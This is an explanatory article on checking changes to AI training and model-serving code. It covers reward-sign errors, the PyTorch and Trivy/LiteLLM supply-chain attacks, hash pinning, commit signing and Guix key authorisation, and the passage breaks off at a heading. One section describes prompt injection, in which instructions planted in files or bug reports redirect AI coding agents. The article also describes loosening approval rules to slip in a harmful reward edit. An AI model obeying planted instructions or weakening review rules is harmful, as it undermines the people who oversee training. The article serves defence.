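# Validating changes to AI training and runtime code: hashes, signed commits, second approvals and sandboxed tests before merge

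## Code changes that affect AI safety, and how they reach a model

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a training program computes from data. Another program, the model server, loads the weights and uses them to answer requests. Both programs are ordinary software that people and AI systems edit every day, and a small edit to either can change what the model learns or how it behaves. Safety-relevant code is any code that can change a model's learning or behaviour, as well as code that measures or restricts that behaviour. Validating a change to such code means checking it before an organisation accepts and runs it.

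Software companies have long used most of these checks to keep bugs and intruders out of products like web browsers, and AI laboratories use them for the same reasons. Fixing the code is enough to remove a bug from a browser, but a bug in training code can also affect the model's weights, and that effect remains after the code is fixed.

### A minus sign in the reward code

Take an invented laboratory that trains a chatbot by reinforcement learning: a program scores the chatbot's answers, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is the reward. In this laboratory it depends on two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how good an answer is and one for how harmful it is, and a single line combines them:

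`reward = quality - 0.5 * harm`

A one-line edit changes the minus to a plus. A polite refusal to answer a dangerous question has quality 0.8 and harm 0, so its reward is 0.8 both before and after the edit. A detailed, harmful answer has quality 0.7 and harm 0.9. Before the edit, its reward is 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25, well below the refusal's. After the edit, its reward is 0.7 + 0.45 = 1.15, so training pushes the chatbot towards the harmful answer. The new line is valid code, is the same length as the old one, and runs without an error. The laboratory in this example is fictional, but OpenAI once reversed the sign of a reward by accident.

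### From a laptop to the weights

The reward line sits in a repository, which stores a project's code and the history of its changes. To edit the line, a developer copies the repository to a laptop, changes the character and records a commit, which is a snapshot of the repository with the author's name, a message and a link to the previous snapshot. Git, the program most projects use, labels each commit with a hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from the data and changes if the data changes. The developer can also add a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The edit is harmless while it exists only on the developer's laptop.

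Next the developer uploads the commit and proposes it to the team. On GitHub, a widely used hosting platform, this proposal is called a pull request. It shows colleagues a "diff", the old lines beside the new ones, which for this edit is one line removed and one added. The proposal also triggers the build system, the automated service that tests code and turns it into the package that runs. This service fetches the proposed code, installs the other software it depends on and runs the project's tests. A colleague reads the diff and approves it. Somebody then merges the change, accepting it into the branch of code that others build on and run. Careful teams make this a protected branch, which the platform lets people change only under set rules, such as a required approval.

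Merging the code does not change the model yet. The build system first has to pack the merged code into a container, a bundle that holds a program and everything it needs to run, and a scheduler has to start that container on a cluster of machines. The plus sign begins to affect the weights only once the training program is running and repeatedly evaluating the reward line.

A change to the model server follows the same path but takes effect sooner, because users get the new behaviour as soon as the server restarts with the new container. It is also easier to undo, since the operator can restart the old container. After a bad training run, the laboratory must restore the old code and then either go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the change or train again.

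The laboratory's own repository holds only a fraction of the code in the container. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) counts the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that companies use to build and run AI systems. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. With indirect dependencies included, the total is 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code, which is more than any team reads. A change to any of those packages can reach a training job without appearing as a proposal in the laboratory's repository, unless the laboratory pins each dependency by its exact hash.

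### Which code is safety-relevant

Reward code is the obvious case. The others are easy to overlook, partly because several of them don't look like code at all.

| Kind of code | What it controls | A small edit that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and loss functions | What training pushes the model towards, or the error it reduces | A reversed sign |
| Data filters | Which documents the model learns from | A looser threshold for toxic text |
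| Evaluation and grading code | The scores that people rely on when they decide on a release | A rule that counts blank answers as passes |
| System prompts | The standing instructions a model receives before a conversation | One deleted sentence |
| Output filters | Which answers reach the user | A category missing from the block list |
| Inference kernels | The low-level arithmetic that turns weights into answers | A switch to less precise numbers |
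| Files that configure the checks | Which tests run, and whose approval a change needs | The reward folder dropped from the list of protected folders |

The data row covers more than filters. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that changing a retry policy, which sets how often a program retries a failed download, can alter the contents of a training set even if the data sources and training code stay the same. They also list serving settings that can send users to a different version of a model, or change its numerical results, without changing the weights. A reviewer who checks Python files closely but approves settings files with little scrutiny will miss these changes.

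A fault in evaluation code gives people wrong information about a model without changing the model itself. If the grading program in the hypothetical laboratory had the same sign error as the reward program, the harmful chatbot would get excellent safety scores.

Edits to the files in the last row deserve the most suspicion. Someone who wants to merge the plus sign without the required approval could first propose a routine-looking edit that removes the reward code's folder from the list of folders requiring approval. They could then merge the reward edit without breaking any rule.

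### Where a bad change comes from

The same plus sign can arrive in four ways, and a check that stops it in one case may be useless in another.

The developer may simply have made a mistake. Perhaps a colleague planned to redefine `harm` as a safety score, where higher is better, and the developer changed the sign to match, but the colleague's change was never merged. The commit would still name its real author, carry a valid signature and have the approval of someone who sincerely thought the line was right, so identity checks would not catch the error. Mistakes also get past good engineers fairly often. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic reviewed the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which had passed whatever checks were in place at the time, and found that an automated reviewer would have caught only about a third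 of them before release.

An insider makes a harmful change deliberately, with a genuine account and key. They know which tests exist and can write a commit message that makes the edit sound like routine tidying. The main obstacles are review by another person and tests whose results the insider cannot alter.

Automated checks usually can't distinguish an outsider with stolen credentials from an insider, but colleagues usually can, since they may notice someone editing reward code at an odd hour from an unfamiliar machine. Outsiders may also attack the build system directly instead of proposing a code change. This happened early in 2026 to LiteLLM, an open-source package that passes requests to many companies' models. Attackers used a compromised dependency in its build process to publish a release that stole cloud credentials and access keys from the machines that installed it. Cesarano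 and Monperrus stress that a compromised build system can add malicious code to its output and still issue valid signatures, because the output does come from the legitimate system.

The newest source of code changes is the AI coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts the use of such tools into six levels by what the tool may do without permission. At the lowest level, the tool suggests the next few words and a person accepts or rejects them. At the fourth, it runs commands and installs packages while a person supervises the session. At the fifth, it plans, writes, tests and submits a change by itself, and the person sees only the finished result, such as a pull request. At the top level, it also starts maintenance tasks on its own. The fifth level matters most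 for validation because the person who approves the finished proposal may be the first human to look at the change.

An agent can get a sign wrong just as a person can. It can also follow instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Agents read source files, bug reports, error messages, documentation, and files of instructions for working in a given repository. The attacker therefore only has to put text where the agent will read it, and doesn't need an account at the laboratory. The resulting commit carries a legitimate name, either the agent's or that of the employee who started it.

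### How much of the code AI now writes

AI writes most of the new code at the leading laboratories. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market prospectus, as reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Google put the AI share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the result, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The available evidence for OpenAI covers how much its staff use AI, not what share of the code AI writes. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that nearly everyone at the company uses its Codex agent, and that the median researcher generated over 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

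These percentages are less certain than they look because they depend on what is counted, and a line of a throwaway script counts as much as a line of the reward function. When Anthropic's chief executive made an earlier claim of 90%, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the figure held for a minority of teams and that the company-wide share of merged lines was more like 50%. Still, the share of code written by AI is almost certainly rising.

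For validation, the volume probably matters more than the share. Europa Press also reports Anthropic's figure that code contributed per engineer per day in the three months to the end of September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If the engineers who write the code also review it, each of them now has about 45 times as much to read, and they can't read that much faster. Better code would help, and by Anthropic's account, which The Decoder quotes, Claude's code went from "somewhat worse" than human code in late 2025 to rough parity in 2026. But at that volume, code as good as human code still contains many more mistakes in total.

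### Why machine-learning code is harder to validate

Two training runs of the same code on the same machines end with different weights, so a test can't simply compare the output with the right answer, as it usually can for ordinary software. Computers round as they add, so the order of an addition can affect the total. In the standard 64-bit format, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes to 0 if the machine adds first and to 1 if it subtracts first. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and the tiny differences compound over millions of training steps. Cesarano and Monperrus call training "inherently non-reproducible", which is a little strong, since engineers can often force a fixed order if they accept slower training, though this is expensive on a very large run.

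Outsiders can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it from source and comparing the two copies. With a model, a mismatch proves nothing, because running the same training code twice can produce different weights. This variation also makes small effects hard to detect. If a safety score drops by a point after a code change, a reviewer has to know how much the score varies between runs of unchanged code. Any decent test would probably detect a reversed sign despite that noise, but it might miss a penalty cut from 0.5 to 0.45.

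The edited reward code produces no error message, whereas ordinary software often fails with one that points to the faulty line. The average reward rises, as it should in a healthy run, because the chatbot is getting better at what the code now rewards, so an engineer who watches only that graph will see nothing wrong. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a similar problem in a deployed chatbot. Within two weeks, a company rebuilds the document index that the chatbot searches, tightens an output filter and edits the system prompt. The answers get worse, but response times and error rates stay normal, so the team may notice only when complaints pile up. By then, any of the three changes could be the cause.

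Finally, people cannot work out what a checkpoint does by reading it, as they can with a container or a system prompt. A checkpoint holds billions of numbers, and inspecting them will not reveal that a mistaken plus sign in the reward code helped to set them. Researchers are developing ways to interpret weights, but they cannot yet certify that a model is free of such a fault.

The code, on the other hand, is perfectly readable. Before the merge, the whole problem is one character in one line, and fixing it costs a few seconds. That is the case for putting so much effort into the period before the merge, when those responsible for a repository need answers to five questions about any proposed change:

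1. Is this the exact code that people looked at and tested?
2. Who made it?
3. Who else agreed to it?
4. What does it do when it runs, and what does it do to the model?
5. Is it what actually runs on the training cluster or the model server, after the build system and everyone with access to it have had their turn?

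## Hash checks: confirming that code has not changed

A hash function turns data of any size, from one line of code to a terabyte of text, into a number of fixed length called a hash, and the same data always produces the same hash. If a team records the hash of the code it reviewed and computes the hash again just before a training run, a match means the run will use the reviewed code.

### How Git chains its hashes

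Git computes a hash for every file, folder and commit. For a file, it hashes the contents with a short label in front that gives the type and the number of bytes. If `reward.py` in the invented laboratory held only the reward line, the label would be `blob 30`, where "blob" is Git's term for the contents of a file. Changing the minus to a plus doesn't change the line's length, so the label stays the same, but the hash is entirely different. For a folder, Git hashes a list of the names and hashes of everything inside. For a commit, it hashes a short text containing the hash of the top folder, the hash of the previous commit, the author's name, the date and the message.

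Each commit includes the previous commit's hash, which links the snapshots into a chain. Suppose the laboratory's repository has three commits, and an attacker wants it to look as if the plus sign had been there since Monday. The identifiers below are made up and shortened from the usual 40 digits.

| Commit | Original identifier | Identifier after the attacker rewrites Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: add the reward code | `4c1e` | `d83a` |
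| Tuesday: tighten the data filter | `9e72` | `51f0` |
| Wednesday: fix a typo in the documentation | `2b06` | `a6c9` |

Changing the sign changes the file's hash, which changes the folder's hash and therefore Monday's identifier. Tuesday's commit contains Monday's identifier, so its own identifier changes too, even though nobody touched the data filter. The same happens to Wednesday's. Anyone who noted `2b06` on Wednesday can tell that something in the history has changed, and so can every developer with an older copy of the repository. *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake* (Chacon, 2026) explains that hashing the latest commit in effect hashes everything before it, which may be millions of files.

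### What it costs to forge a match

There are far more possible files than possible hashes, so some pairs of different files must share a hash. Such a pair is a collision, and a hash function is secure only if nobody can find one.

A hash of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so two different files have the same hash with probability 1/2ⁿ. Since k files form about k²/2 pairs, a match becomes likely once k reaches roughly 2^(n/2). SHA-1, which Git has used since 2005, produces 160-bit hashes, so an attacker who can only try files at random would need about 2⁸⁰ files, or roughly 10²⁴, to find a match. For SHA-256, a newer function that produces 256-bit hashes, the attacker would need 2¹²⁸ files, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

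SHA-1 falls well short of that ideal. In 2017, researchers produced two valid PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, an attack they named SHAttered. According to the Git project's list of planned breaking changes, the attack takes 2⁶³ operations, about 131,000 times fewer than 2⁸⁰. A 2020 attack that takes a similar amount of computation lets the attacker choose a different beginning for each file, which makes it easier to build a harmless file and a harmful one that have the same hash. Chacon estimates that a deliberate collision now costs a few tens of thousands of dollars, which anyone seriously trying to sabotage an AI laboratory could afford.

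A collision is of limited use because the attacker has to create both files. An insider could still get a colleague to approve the harmless file and later swap in the harmful one. Replacing a file that someone else has already written requires a second preimage, meaning a new file that matches an existing hash. Finding one takes about 2¹⁶⁰ attempts with an ideal 160-bit function, and nobody has a practical way to do it for SHA-1. Colliding files also contain stretches of random-looking bytes, which a reviewer would probably notice in a short Python file but not in a compiled library.

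Git has a partial defence against collision attacks. According to DeployHQ, a code deployment company, Git 2.13.0 switched to a hardened version of SHA-1 that stops if it detects patterns that known attacks leave in the data. The Git developers expect researchers to find further attacks, so they plan to make SHA-256 the default for new repositories in Git 3.0.

That release is close but has not come out. The first preview of Git 2.98 appeared shortly before 2 December 2026, and its release notes call it the "antepenultimate release" before 3.0, as Nesbitt reported in *This Week in Source Control* (2026). Git has been able to manage SHA-256 repositories since 2020, but the services around it have been slow to add support, and DeployHQ found in September 2026 that GitHub and Bitbucket still had not. SHA-1 and SHA-256 repositories also need a way to exchange commits. *Git considers SHA-256,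 Rust, LLMs, and more* (Corbet, 2025) reports that the developer doing nearly all of that work estimated it would take 200 to 400 patches, of which he had finished about 100.

Chacon thinks switching away from SHA-1 will take everyone a lot of time for almost no practical benefit. For most projects he is probably right. A laboratory that keeps compiled files in its repositories and worries about insiders has a better reason to switch, once its hosting platform allows it. But breaking SHA-1 is an expensive way to get bad code into a training job, and attackers have often succeeded with the cheaper method of changing which code a name refers to.

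### Names that can point to something else

A commit hash covers only the files in the repository. The repository often lists the rest of the code in a training container only by package name.

In December 2022, an attacker exploited one of those names to target users of PyTorch, a library that many laboratories use to train models. PyTorch's developers publish a "nightly" build of the newest code each day. At the time, it depended on a package called `torchtriton`, which the developers kept in their own package store. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, the public store for Python packages, so the attacker registered it and uploaded a malicious package there. Python's installer, pip, searched both stores for `torchtriton` and took the attacker's copy. From 25 to 30 December, people who used pip to install the nightly build on Linux got a program that collected SSH keys (used to log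 in to other machines) and other files from their home folders. PyTorch's developers then renamed the dependency and reserved the old name on PyPI.

The attack changed neither PyTorch's repository nor its own package store. If the victims had pinned the package by giving pip the hash of the file they expected, pip would have rejected the attacker's copy, whichever store it came from. Pinning is a poor fit for nightly builds, though, because people install them to get a different file each day.

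### Pinning each input to an AI job

Every kind of input has a convenient way to refer to it and a safer one.

| Input | Reference that can change | Pinned reference |
|---|---|---|
| Python package | `litellm` | `litellm==1.82.6` plus the SHA-256 hash of the file |
| Container | `trivy:latest` | `trivy@sha256:` plus the digest |
| Build action | `trivy-action@0.34.2` | `trivy-action@` plus the full commit hash |
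| Model with its own code | `revision="main"` | `revision=` plus the full commit hash |
| Dataset | A file name or web address | The file name plus its SHA-256 hash, in a list that the team reviews |

For Python packages, the pinned references go in a lock file, which lists every package a project uses and its hash. The file must also include indirect dependencies, which make up most of the packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted in AI projects. With the option `--require-hashes`, pip stops if any package lacks a hash or doesn't match its hash. Many teams use `pip freeze` to produce the list, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that it records only names and version numbers, so its output is not a lock file.

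A container's digest works much like the hash of a Git folder. It is the hash of a short file that lists the hash of each layer. But pinning a base container's digest is not enough if the instructions for building on it include a plain `pip install litellm`, because that command fetches whatever version is current on the day of the build.

Build actions are steps that a project's automated build on GitHub can use from other repositories, for instance to scan code for vulnerabilities. The build file names the action and usually a version tag, a readable label that points to a commit. The action's owner can move that tag to a different commit at any time. Pinning to a commit hash instead keeps the action's own code fixed, but if that code downloads the latest version of some program, the downloaded program can still change.

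Code that comes with a model is easy to miss. Models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, can include Python files, usually because the model has an unusual design that standard software can't load. Setting `trust_remote_code=True` in Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads those files and runs them with the job's full permissions. By default the library uses the newest commit, so the model's owner, or anyone who has stolen the owner's password, can change what runs on the laboratory's cluster without submitting the change to the laboratory for review. Setting `revision` to a full commit hash fixes both the weights and the code stored beside them. Some models load their code from another repository, whose version must be fixed separately with `code_revision`. A laboratory that plans to use such a model for a long time may do better to copy the Python files into its own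 repository and review them like any other code.

Datasets are usually too large for Git, but a list of their file hashes is small enough. The training job can hash each file as it reads it and stop at the first mismatch. At one gigabyte per second, a single processor core can hash ten terabytes in just under three hours, and the work is easy to split among cores. The hash list would also expose the problem that Cesarano and Monperrus describe, in which a changed retry policy silently alters the contents of a training set. Hashes matter even more for datasets published as lists of web addresses, because whoever controls an address can replace the page or image there after the dataset is published.

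### Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM, the package that passes requests to many companies' models, began with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security. Projects run Trivy during their builds to find known vulnerabilities. According to Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build automation in late February and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the public vulnerability record for the attack, notes that the replacement took a few days, during which someone with a token that still worked could have read the new credentials.

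On 19 March the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action`, the build action that runs Trivy, to malicious commits. They did the same to all seven tags of a companion action, `setup-trivy`, and published a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4. Builds that specified an old version of the action by its tag now fetched the attackers' code, even though no one had edited the build files.

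The attackers forged a commit for each tag by starting from the newest genuine code, replacing one file, and copying the author, dates and message from the commit the tag had previously pointed to. The first half of the 204-line replacement file searched the build machine for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. The second half was the real scanning code, so users saw a normal scan. Anyone who checked the hash chain could still detect the forgeries, because commits supposedly from 2021 and 2022 listed a commit from March 2026 as their predecessor.

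GitHub's website showed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags. Aqua suggests the attackers may have published locked releases after moving the tags, which would have fixed the malicious versions in place. Aqua advises ignoring the badge and pinning to full commit hashes.

The damage reached LiteLLM five days later, on 24 March, when somebody uploaded two malicious versions of the package, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. Both versions collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded a particular part of LiteLLM, but 1.82.8 added a file that ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for an unrelated program. None of the malicious code was in LiteLLM's repository. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the attacker bypassed the project's build process and uploaded the packages directly, so a reviewer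 who read every commit would not have found it.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame the Trivy compromise. They say that their build installed Trivy without pinning it, that the scan ran in the same environment as the long-lived credentials for publishing packages, and that a compromised copy of Trivy read those credentials. Boost Security looked for evidence of this and found none. Its *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that every build log sampled from 19 to 24 March shows the clean version, 0.69.3, and that LiteLLM did not use `trivy-action`. A developer might have run the compromised version on a laptop, or a different build job might have fetched it. Trivy is still the most likely source, but the exact route is unconfirmed.

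The bad packages were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, according to PyPI. LiteLLM's estimate of about 40 minutes can't be right if, as PyPI records, the first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. People and automated systems downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times while they were available. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 over a period that long, so nearly half of installs took whatever version was newest.

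Pinning would have stopped only some steps of this attack. It would not have prevented the original break-in at Trivy, which came from a misconfiguration. It would have protected any project using `trivy-action` that had recorded a commit hash before 19 March. If the founders' account is right, it would also have kept the compromised scanner out of LiteLLM's build. Once the attackers had the publishing credentials, LiteLLM's own lock files could not stop the upload.

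Pinning LiteLLM to a version number, even without a hash, would have protected people who installed it, because the attackers published new versions and left the old ones alone. Customers who ran the project's official container escaped the attack because its build pins the versions of its dependencies. A version number did not protect against the moved Trivy tags, because the attackers had changed which code the version numbers pointed to.

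LiteLLM's developers afterwards used hashes to find out which earlier releases people could trust. They downloaded the published files for versions 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, computed each file's SHA-256 hash, compared its contents with the matching Git commit, and published the results in a table. They also pinned their build actions.

### When the hash matches and the code is still bad

A matching hash shows that code has not changed since somebody recorded the hash, but it is no evidence that the code was good at that time. The commit with the plus sign in the reward line has a valid hash. A developer who created a lock file at noon UTC on 24 March 2026 could have recorded the hash of a malicious LiteLLM package, and pip would then have accepted that package at every install because its hash matched.

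The expected hash also has to come from somewhere the attacker can't change. A hash posted on the same download page as the file is weak protection, because an intruder who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too. A lock file in a protected repository is better, but when a change replaces one 64-character hash with another, a reviewer can't tell by looking whether the new one is right. Someone has to recompute it or compare it with an independent source.

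The Trivy attackers also showed that a hash can pin a build to the wrong code. GitHub stores a repository together with its forks, which are copies under other people's accounts, so a build can fetch a commit that exists only in an attacker's fork as if it belonged to the original project. This is called an impostor commit. Aqua found one aimed at `actions/checkout`, the action that many builds use to fetch their own source code. According to Boost Security, the commit inserted malicious source code while Trivy's release build was running, so the code never appeared in Trivy's repository. A build file can refer to an impostor commit only by its hash, so the reference looks like careful pinning to a reviewer. Zizmor, a free build-file scanner that PyPI recommends, can detect both impostor commits and unpinned references.

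Pinned code also keeps any security holes that people discover later until someone updates the pin. Updating immediately, however, brings back the risk of installing a release like LiteLLM 1.82.8. PyPI suggests a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore packages less than, for example, three days old. Three days would have been ample for LiteLLM, where someone first reported the problem in less than an hour and a half, but a cooldown works only if somebody else installs the package first and notices the problem. It also delays urgent fixes, so Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used programs that propose dependency updates, skip it for security updates by default. That seems the right tradeoff for most projects, but each update still changes the hashes in the lock file, and a team that approves updates without reviewing them loses much of the protection that pinning provides.

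A hash also does not establish who wrote the code. Git includes the author's name in the text it hashes, but it accepts any name the committer types. The forged Trivy commits carried the names and email addresses of real developers, and all of the commits had valid hashes.

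## Signed commits: confirming who made a change

Git takes the author's name and email address from a settings file on the developer's computer, and the developer can enter any name and address there. So an insider at the invented laboratory could commit the plus sign under the name of a colleague, Alice. If Alice signs all her commits with a private key that only she holds, the insider can still use her name but can't produce her signature.

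### How GitHub displays a false author

GitHub attributes a commit to the account that matches its email address. In *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used two dummy accounts to show that this allows impersonation. They copied one account's name and email address from the history of a public repository and used them in a commit uploaded from the other account. GitHub displayed the victim's profile beside the commit. The commit did not appear in either account's activity overview, so the victim had no obvious way to find out.

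An attacker using a false name still needs permission to upload code to a repository, or someone to accept the proposed change. But the false name can make a reviewer less careful and mislead the investigation afterwards. In 2021, attackers pushed malicious commits to the source code of PHP, a widely used programming language, under the names of legitimate developers.

AI agents are as easy to impersonate in commits as people are. A developer writing on the blog safnet (2025) copied the details of GitHub's Copilot agent from an earlier commit and used them to make a new commit that appeared to be Copilot's. The only sign that it was fake was a missing "Verified" label. An insider could use the same method to blame an agent for a change they made themselves.

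### What a signature covers

Inside Git, a signed commit by Alice looks roughly like this (the identifiers are invented, and the dates and signature are left out):

```
tree 83fa
parent 2b06
author Alice <alice@lab.example>
committer Alice <alice@lab.example>
gpgsig (signature)

Match reward to the new harm score
```

The `tree` line holds the hash of the top folder, and the `parent` line holds the hash of the previous commit. The author wrote the change and the committer recorded it. They can be different people, for instance when Alice applies a change that Bob sent her by email.

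To sign the commit, Git signs this text without the `gpgsig` part, using Alice's private key, and inserts the signature as the `gpgsig` part. It then hashes everything, including the signature, to get the commit's identifier. To check the signature, a program removes the `gpgsig` part and tests the signature against the remaining text and Alice's public key. The test fails if anyone has changed even one character of the text.

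The signature covers the files only through the hash in the `tree` line, so it is only as strong as that hash. After a SHA-1 collision, Alice's signature on the harmless file would also be valid for the harmful one. Bitcoin's developers guard against this by adding a SHA-512 hash of all the files to the message of each commit they sign.

A commit can also have more than one valid identifier. Ginesin (2026), in *Git Hash Chain Malleability*, showed that someone without the private key can re-encode a valid signature to produce a second commit with the same files, author and message but a different hash. GitHub marks both as Verified. A block list that names a malicious commit only by its hash will miss the second commit, so a defender should also block the hash in the `tree` line, which is the same in both. The technique does not let an attacker change any code, and a build that pins the original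 hash still gets the original commit.

Checking a signature also requires knowing that the public key is really Alice's. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* describes three kinds of key:

| Kind of key | How GitHub links it to a person | Practical differences |
|---|---|---|
| GPG | The developer uploads the public key to their account | Can expire or be revoked, but takes more work to set up |
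| SSH | The developer uploads the public key to their account | Simplest to create, and can be the same key the developer logs in with |
| S/MIME | An authority that GitHub trusts has issued a certificate for the key | Needs no upload, and usually comes from an employer |

Setting up an SSH key takes a few minutes. According to The Strategy Unit's *Verifying Git Commits* (2025), the developer generates the key, tells Git where it is, turns on automatic signing with `git config --global commit.gpgsign true`, and uploads the public half to GitHub as a signing key. People often forget the upload, and without it GitHub can't match the signature to an account.

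### What the "Verified" label means

By default, GitHub puts no label on an unsigned commit, so a reviewer has to notice that the label is missing. A developer can turn on "vigilant mode", which makes GitHub flag unsigned commits that carry their name.

| Commit that names Alice as author | Label by default | Label if Alice uses vigilant mode |
|---|---|---|
| Alice signed it with her registered key | Verified | Verified |
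| Bob committed and signed it with his own key | Verified | Partially verified |
| It has a signature that GitHub can't verify | Unverified | Unverified |
| Nobody signed it | None | Unverified |

The second row is the dangerous one because Bob can write the plus sign, name Alice as the author, sign as himself and get a green "Verified" label. The signature is genuine, but it is Bob's, so it is no evidence that Alice agreed to the change. A laboratory that relies on these labels should turn on vigilant mode for everyone and check the committer as well as the author.

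An administrator can also set a protected branch to reject any commit that isn't signed and verified. This blocks unsigned forgeries but would not stop Bob.

### Commits that GitHub signs itself

When someone edits a file or merges a proposal on GitHub's website, GitHub records itself as the committer and signs with its own key, which it calls "web-flow". The signature shows that GitHub made the commit for a logged-in account, so it is only as trustworthy as that login. Anyone who steals Alice's browser session can edit the reward line on the website and get a Verified commit without her private key. Sharma and colleagues point out that an intruder inside the hosting service could do the same for every project on it.

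Most signed commits in public repositories were signed by a platform rather than by the author. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, searched 5.87 billion commits from public repositories and found signatures on 17.59% of them. GitHub's web-flow key alone had been used to sign commits under more than 30 million author names. Of 62.6 million authors, half had no signed commits, and nearly all the rest had signatures only from a platform. Only 0.74% had ever signed with a key that appeared to be their own.

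### Signing with a login and a public log

A private key that lasts for years can leak at any time in those years. Gitsign, a program from the open-source project Sigstore, avoids the problem by making a new key for a few minutes at a time. The usual name for this is "keyless" signing, although it does use a key. Sigstore's *Gitsign* documentation describes roughly these steps:

1. Alice runs `git commit`. Gitsign creates a temporary key pair and opens a browser window, where she logs in with an account such as Google or GitHub.
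2. Sigstore's certificate service, Fulcio, issues a certificate linking the temporary public key to her email address. It expires after ten minutes.
3. Gitsign signs the commit and stores the signature and the certificate inside it.
4. Gitsign adds an entry to Rekor, a public log. By the account in Sigstore's *Gitsign FAQ*, the entry holds the certificate and a hash of the commit's identifier.

The certificate has expired by the time a colleague checks the commit, but the log entry shows that Alice signed while it was still valid. The colleague should run `gitsign verify` with the email address and login provider they expect. Git's own command, `git verify-commit`, confirms that the signature is valid and has a log entry, but it doesn't check who signed, so it would also accept a commit that an attacker signed under their own identity.

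If an attacker takes over Alice's Google account, they can get a certificate in her name. But they also need a log entry for the signature to pass verification, and nobody can quietly delete an entry, because outside parties keep checking that the log has only been added to. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes `rekor-monitor`, a program that watches the log and raises an alert when a chosen identity appears in it. Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* gives a setup that runs every hour. A laboratory could also compare the log with the hashes of its known commits to find signatures under Alice's name that it can't account for.

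The log can't stop the bad commit, and it is little use if nobody watches it. An hour may also be too long if the training job starts ten minutes after the merge.

Gitsign has practical drawbacks too. The public log can reveal employees' email addresses, so a secretive laboratory would want to run its own copy of Sigstore. GitHub does not mark Gitsign signatures as Verified, partly because it doesn't trust Sigstore's certificate authority, so a branch rule that requires verified commits would reject commits signed with Gitsign. Until version 0.16.0, the `gitsign verify` command could accept a deliberately malformed commit whose signature covered different files from the ones Git would use. OSV's *GHSA-7rmh-48mx-2vwc* (2026) rates that flaw medium severity.

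### Guix: checking that the signer had permission

Anyone can sign a commit with their own key, so GitHub's "Verified" label does not show whether the signer was allowed to change the project. Projects usually address this by restricting who can push to the repository, but that fails if someone breaks into the server that hosts it.

GNU Guix, a system for installing software on Linux, solves this with a list inside the repository itself. The file `.guix-authorizations` names the keys that may sign commits. A commit counts only if the list in its parent commit includes the signer's key. If it is a merge with two parents, both lists must include the key. Courtès (2022), who has worked on Guix since its beginning, calls this the authorisation invariant. Here is how it would work at the invented laboratory:

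| Commit | Change | Signed by | Keys listed in the parent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Creates the list, with Alice's key on it | Alice | None | Trusted as the starting point |
| B | Adds Bob's key to the list | Alice | Alice | Accepted |
| C | Edits the data filter | Bob | Alice and Bob | Accepted |

If Bob had signed commit B himself to add his key, the check would have rejected it, because the list in commit A contains only Alice's key. If the check used the list in the commit being checked, anyone could add their own key and sign with it in the same commit.

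Users can't verify commit A using the repository alone, so they have to get its hash and Alice's key from somewhere else. Guix includes both in the software that people install.

Suppose a thief takes Bob's laptop, and Alice makes a commit D that removes Bob's key. Commit C stays valid because Bob was on the list in B, but anything the thief adds after D fails the check. The thief could still start a new branch from C, where Bob's key is still authorized, so by default Guix refuses to update from D to any commit that doesn't descend from D. Guix ignores the expiry dates of keys because a thief can forge the date on a signature but not the order of the commits.

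The system has worked well in practice. When Courtès wrote, it had been running for almost two years and had covered more than 32,000 commits. When a developer once signed a commit with an unauthorised key by mistake, users' updates failed immediately and the team removed the commit within minutes. The check handles 600 to 700 commits a second on a laptop, and the command `guix git authenticate` runs it on any Git repository.

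Its main drawback is inconvenience. GitHub's merge button signs with GitHub's key, which isn't on the list, so somebody has to merge and sign on their own machine. The developers of Nix, a similar system, rejected a proposal to require signed commits partly for this reason, and partly because they already trust GitHub. That choice is sensible for a laboratory's documentation, but for its reward code, signing each merge by hand seems worthwhile to avoid having to trust the host. The current format gives everyone on the list access to every file, though Courtès notes that it could be extended to support permissions on individual files. The scheme also can't help if Bob himself is the attacker.

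### How few developers sign

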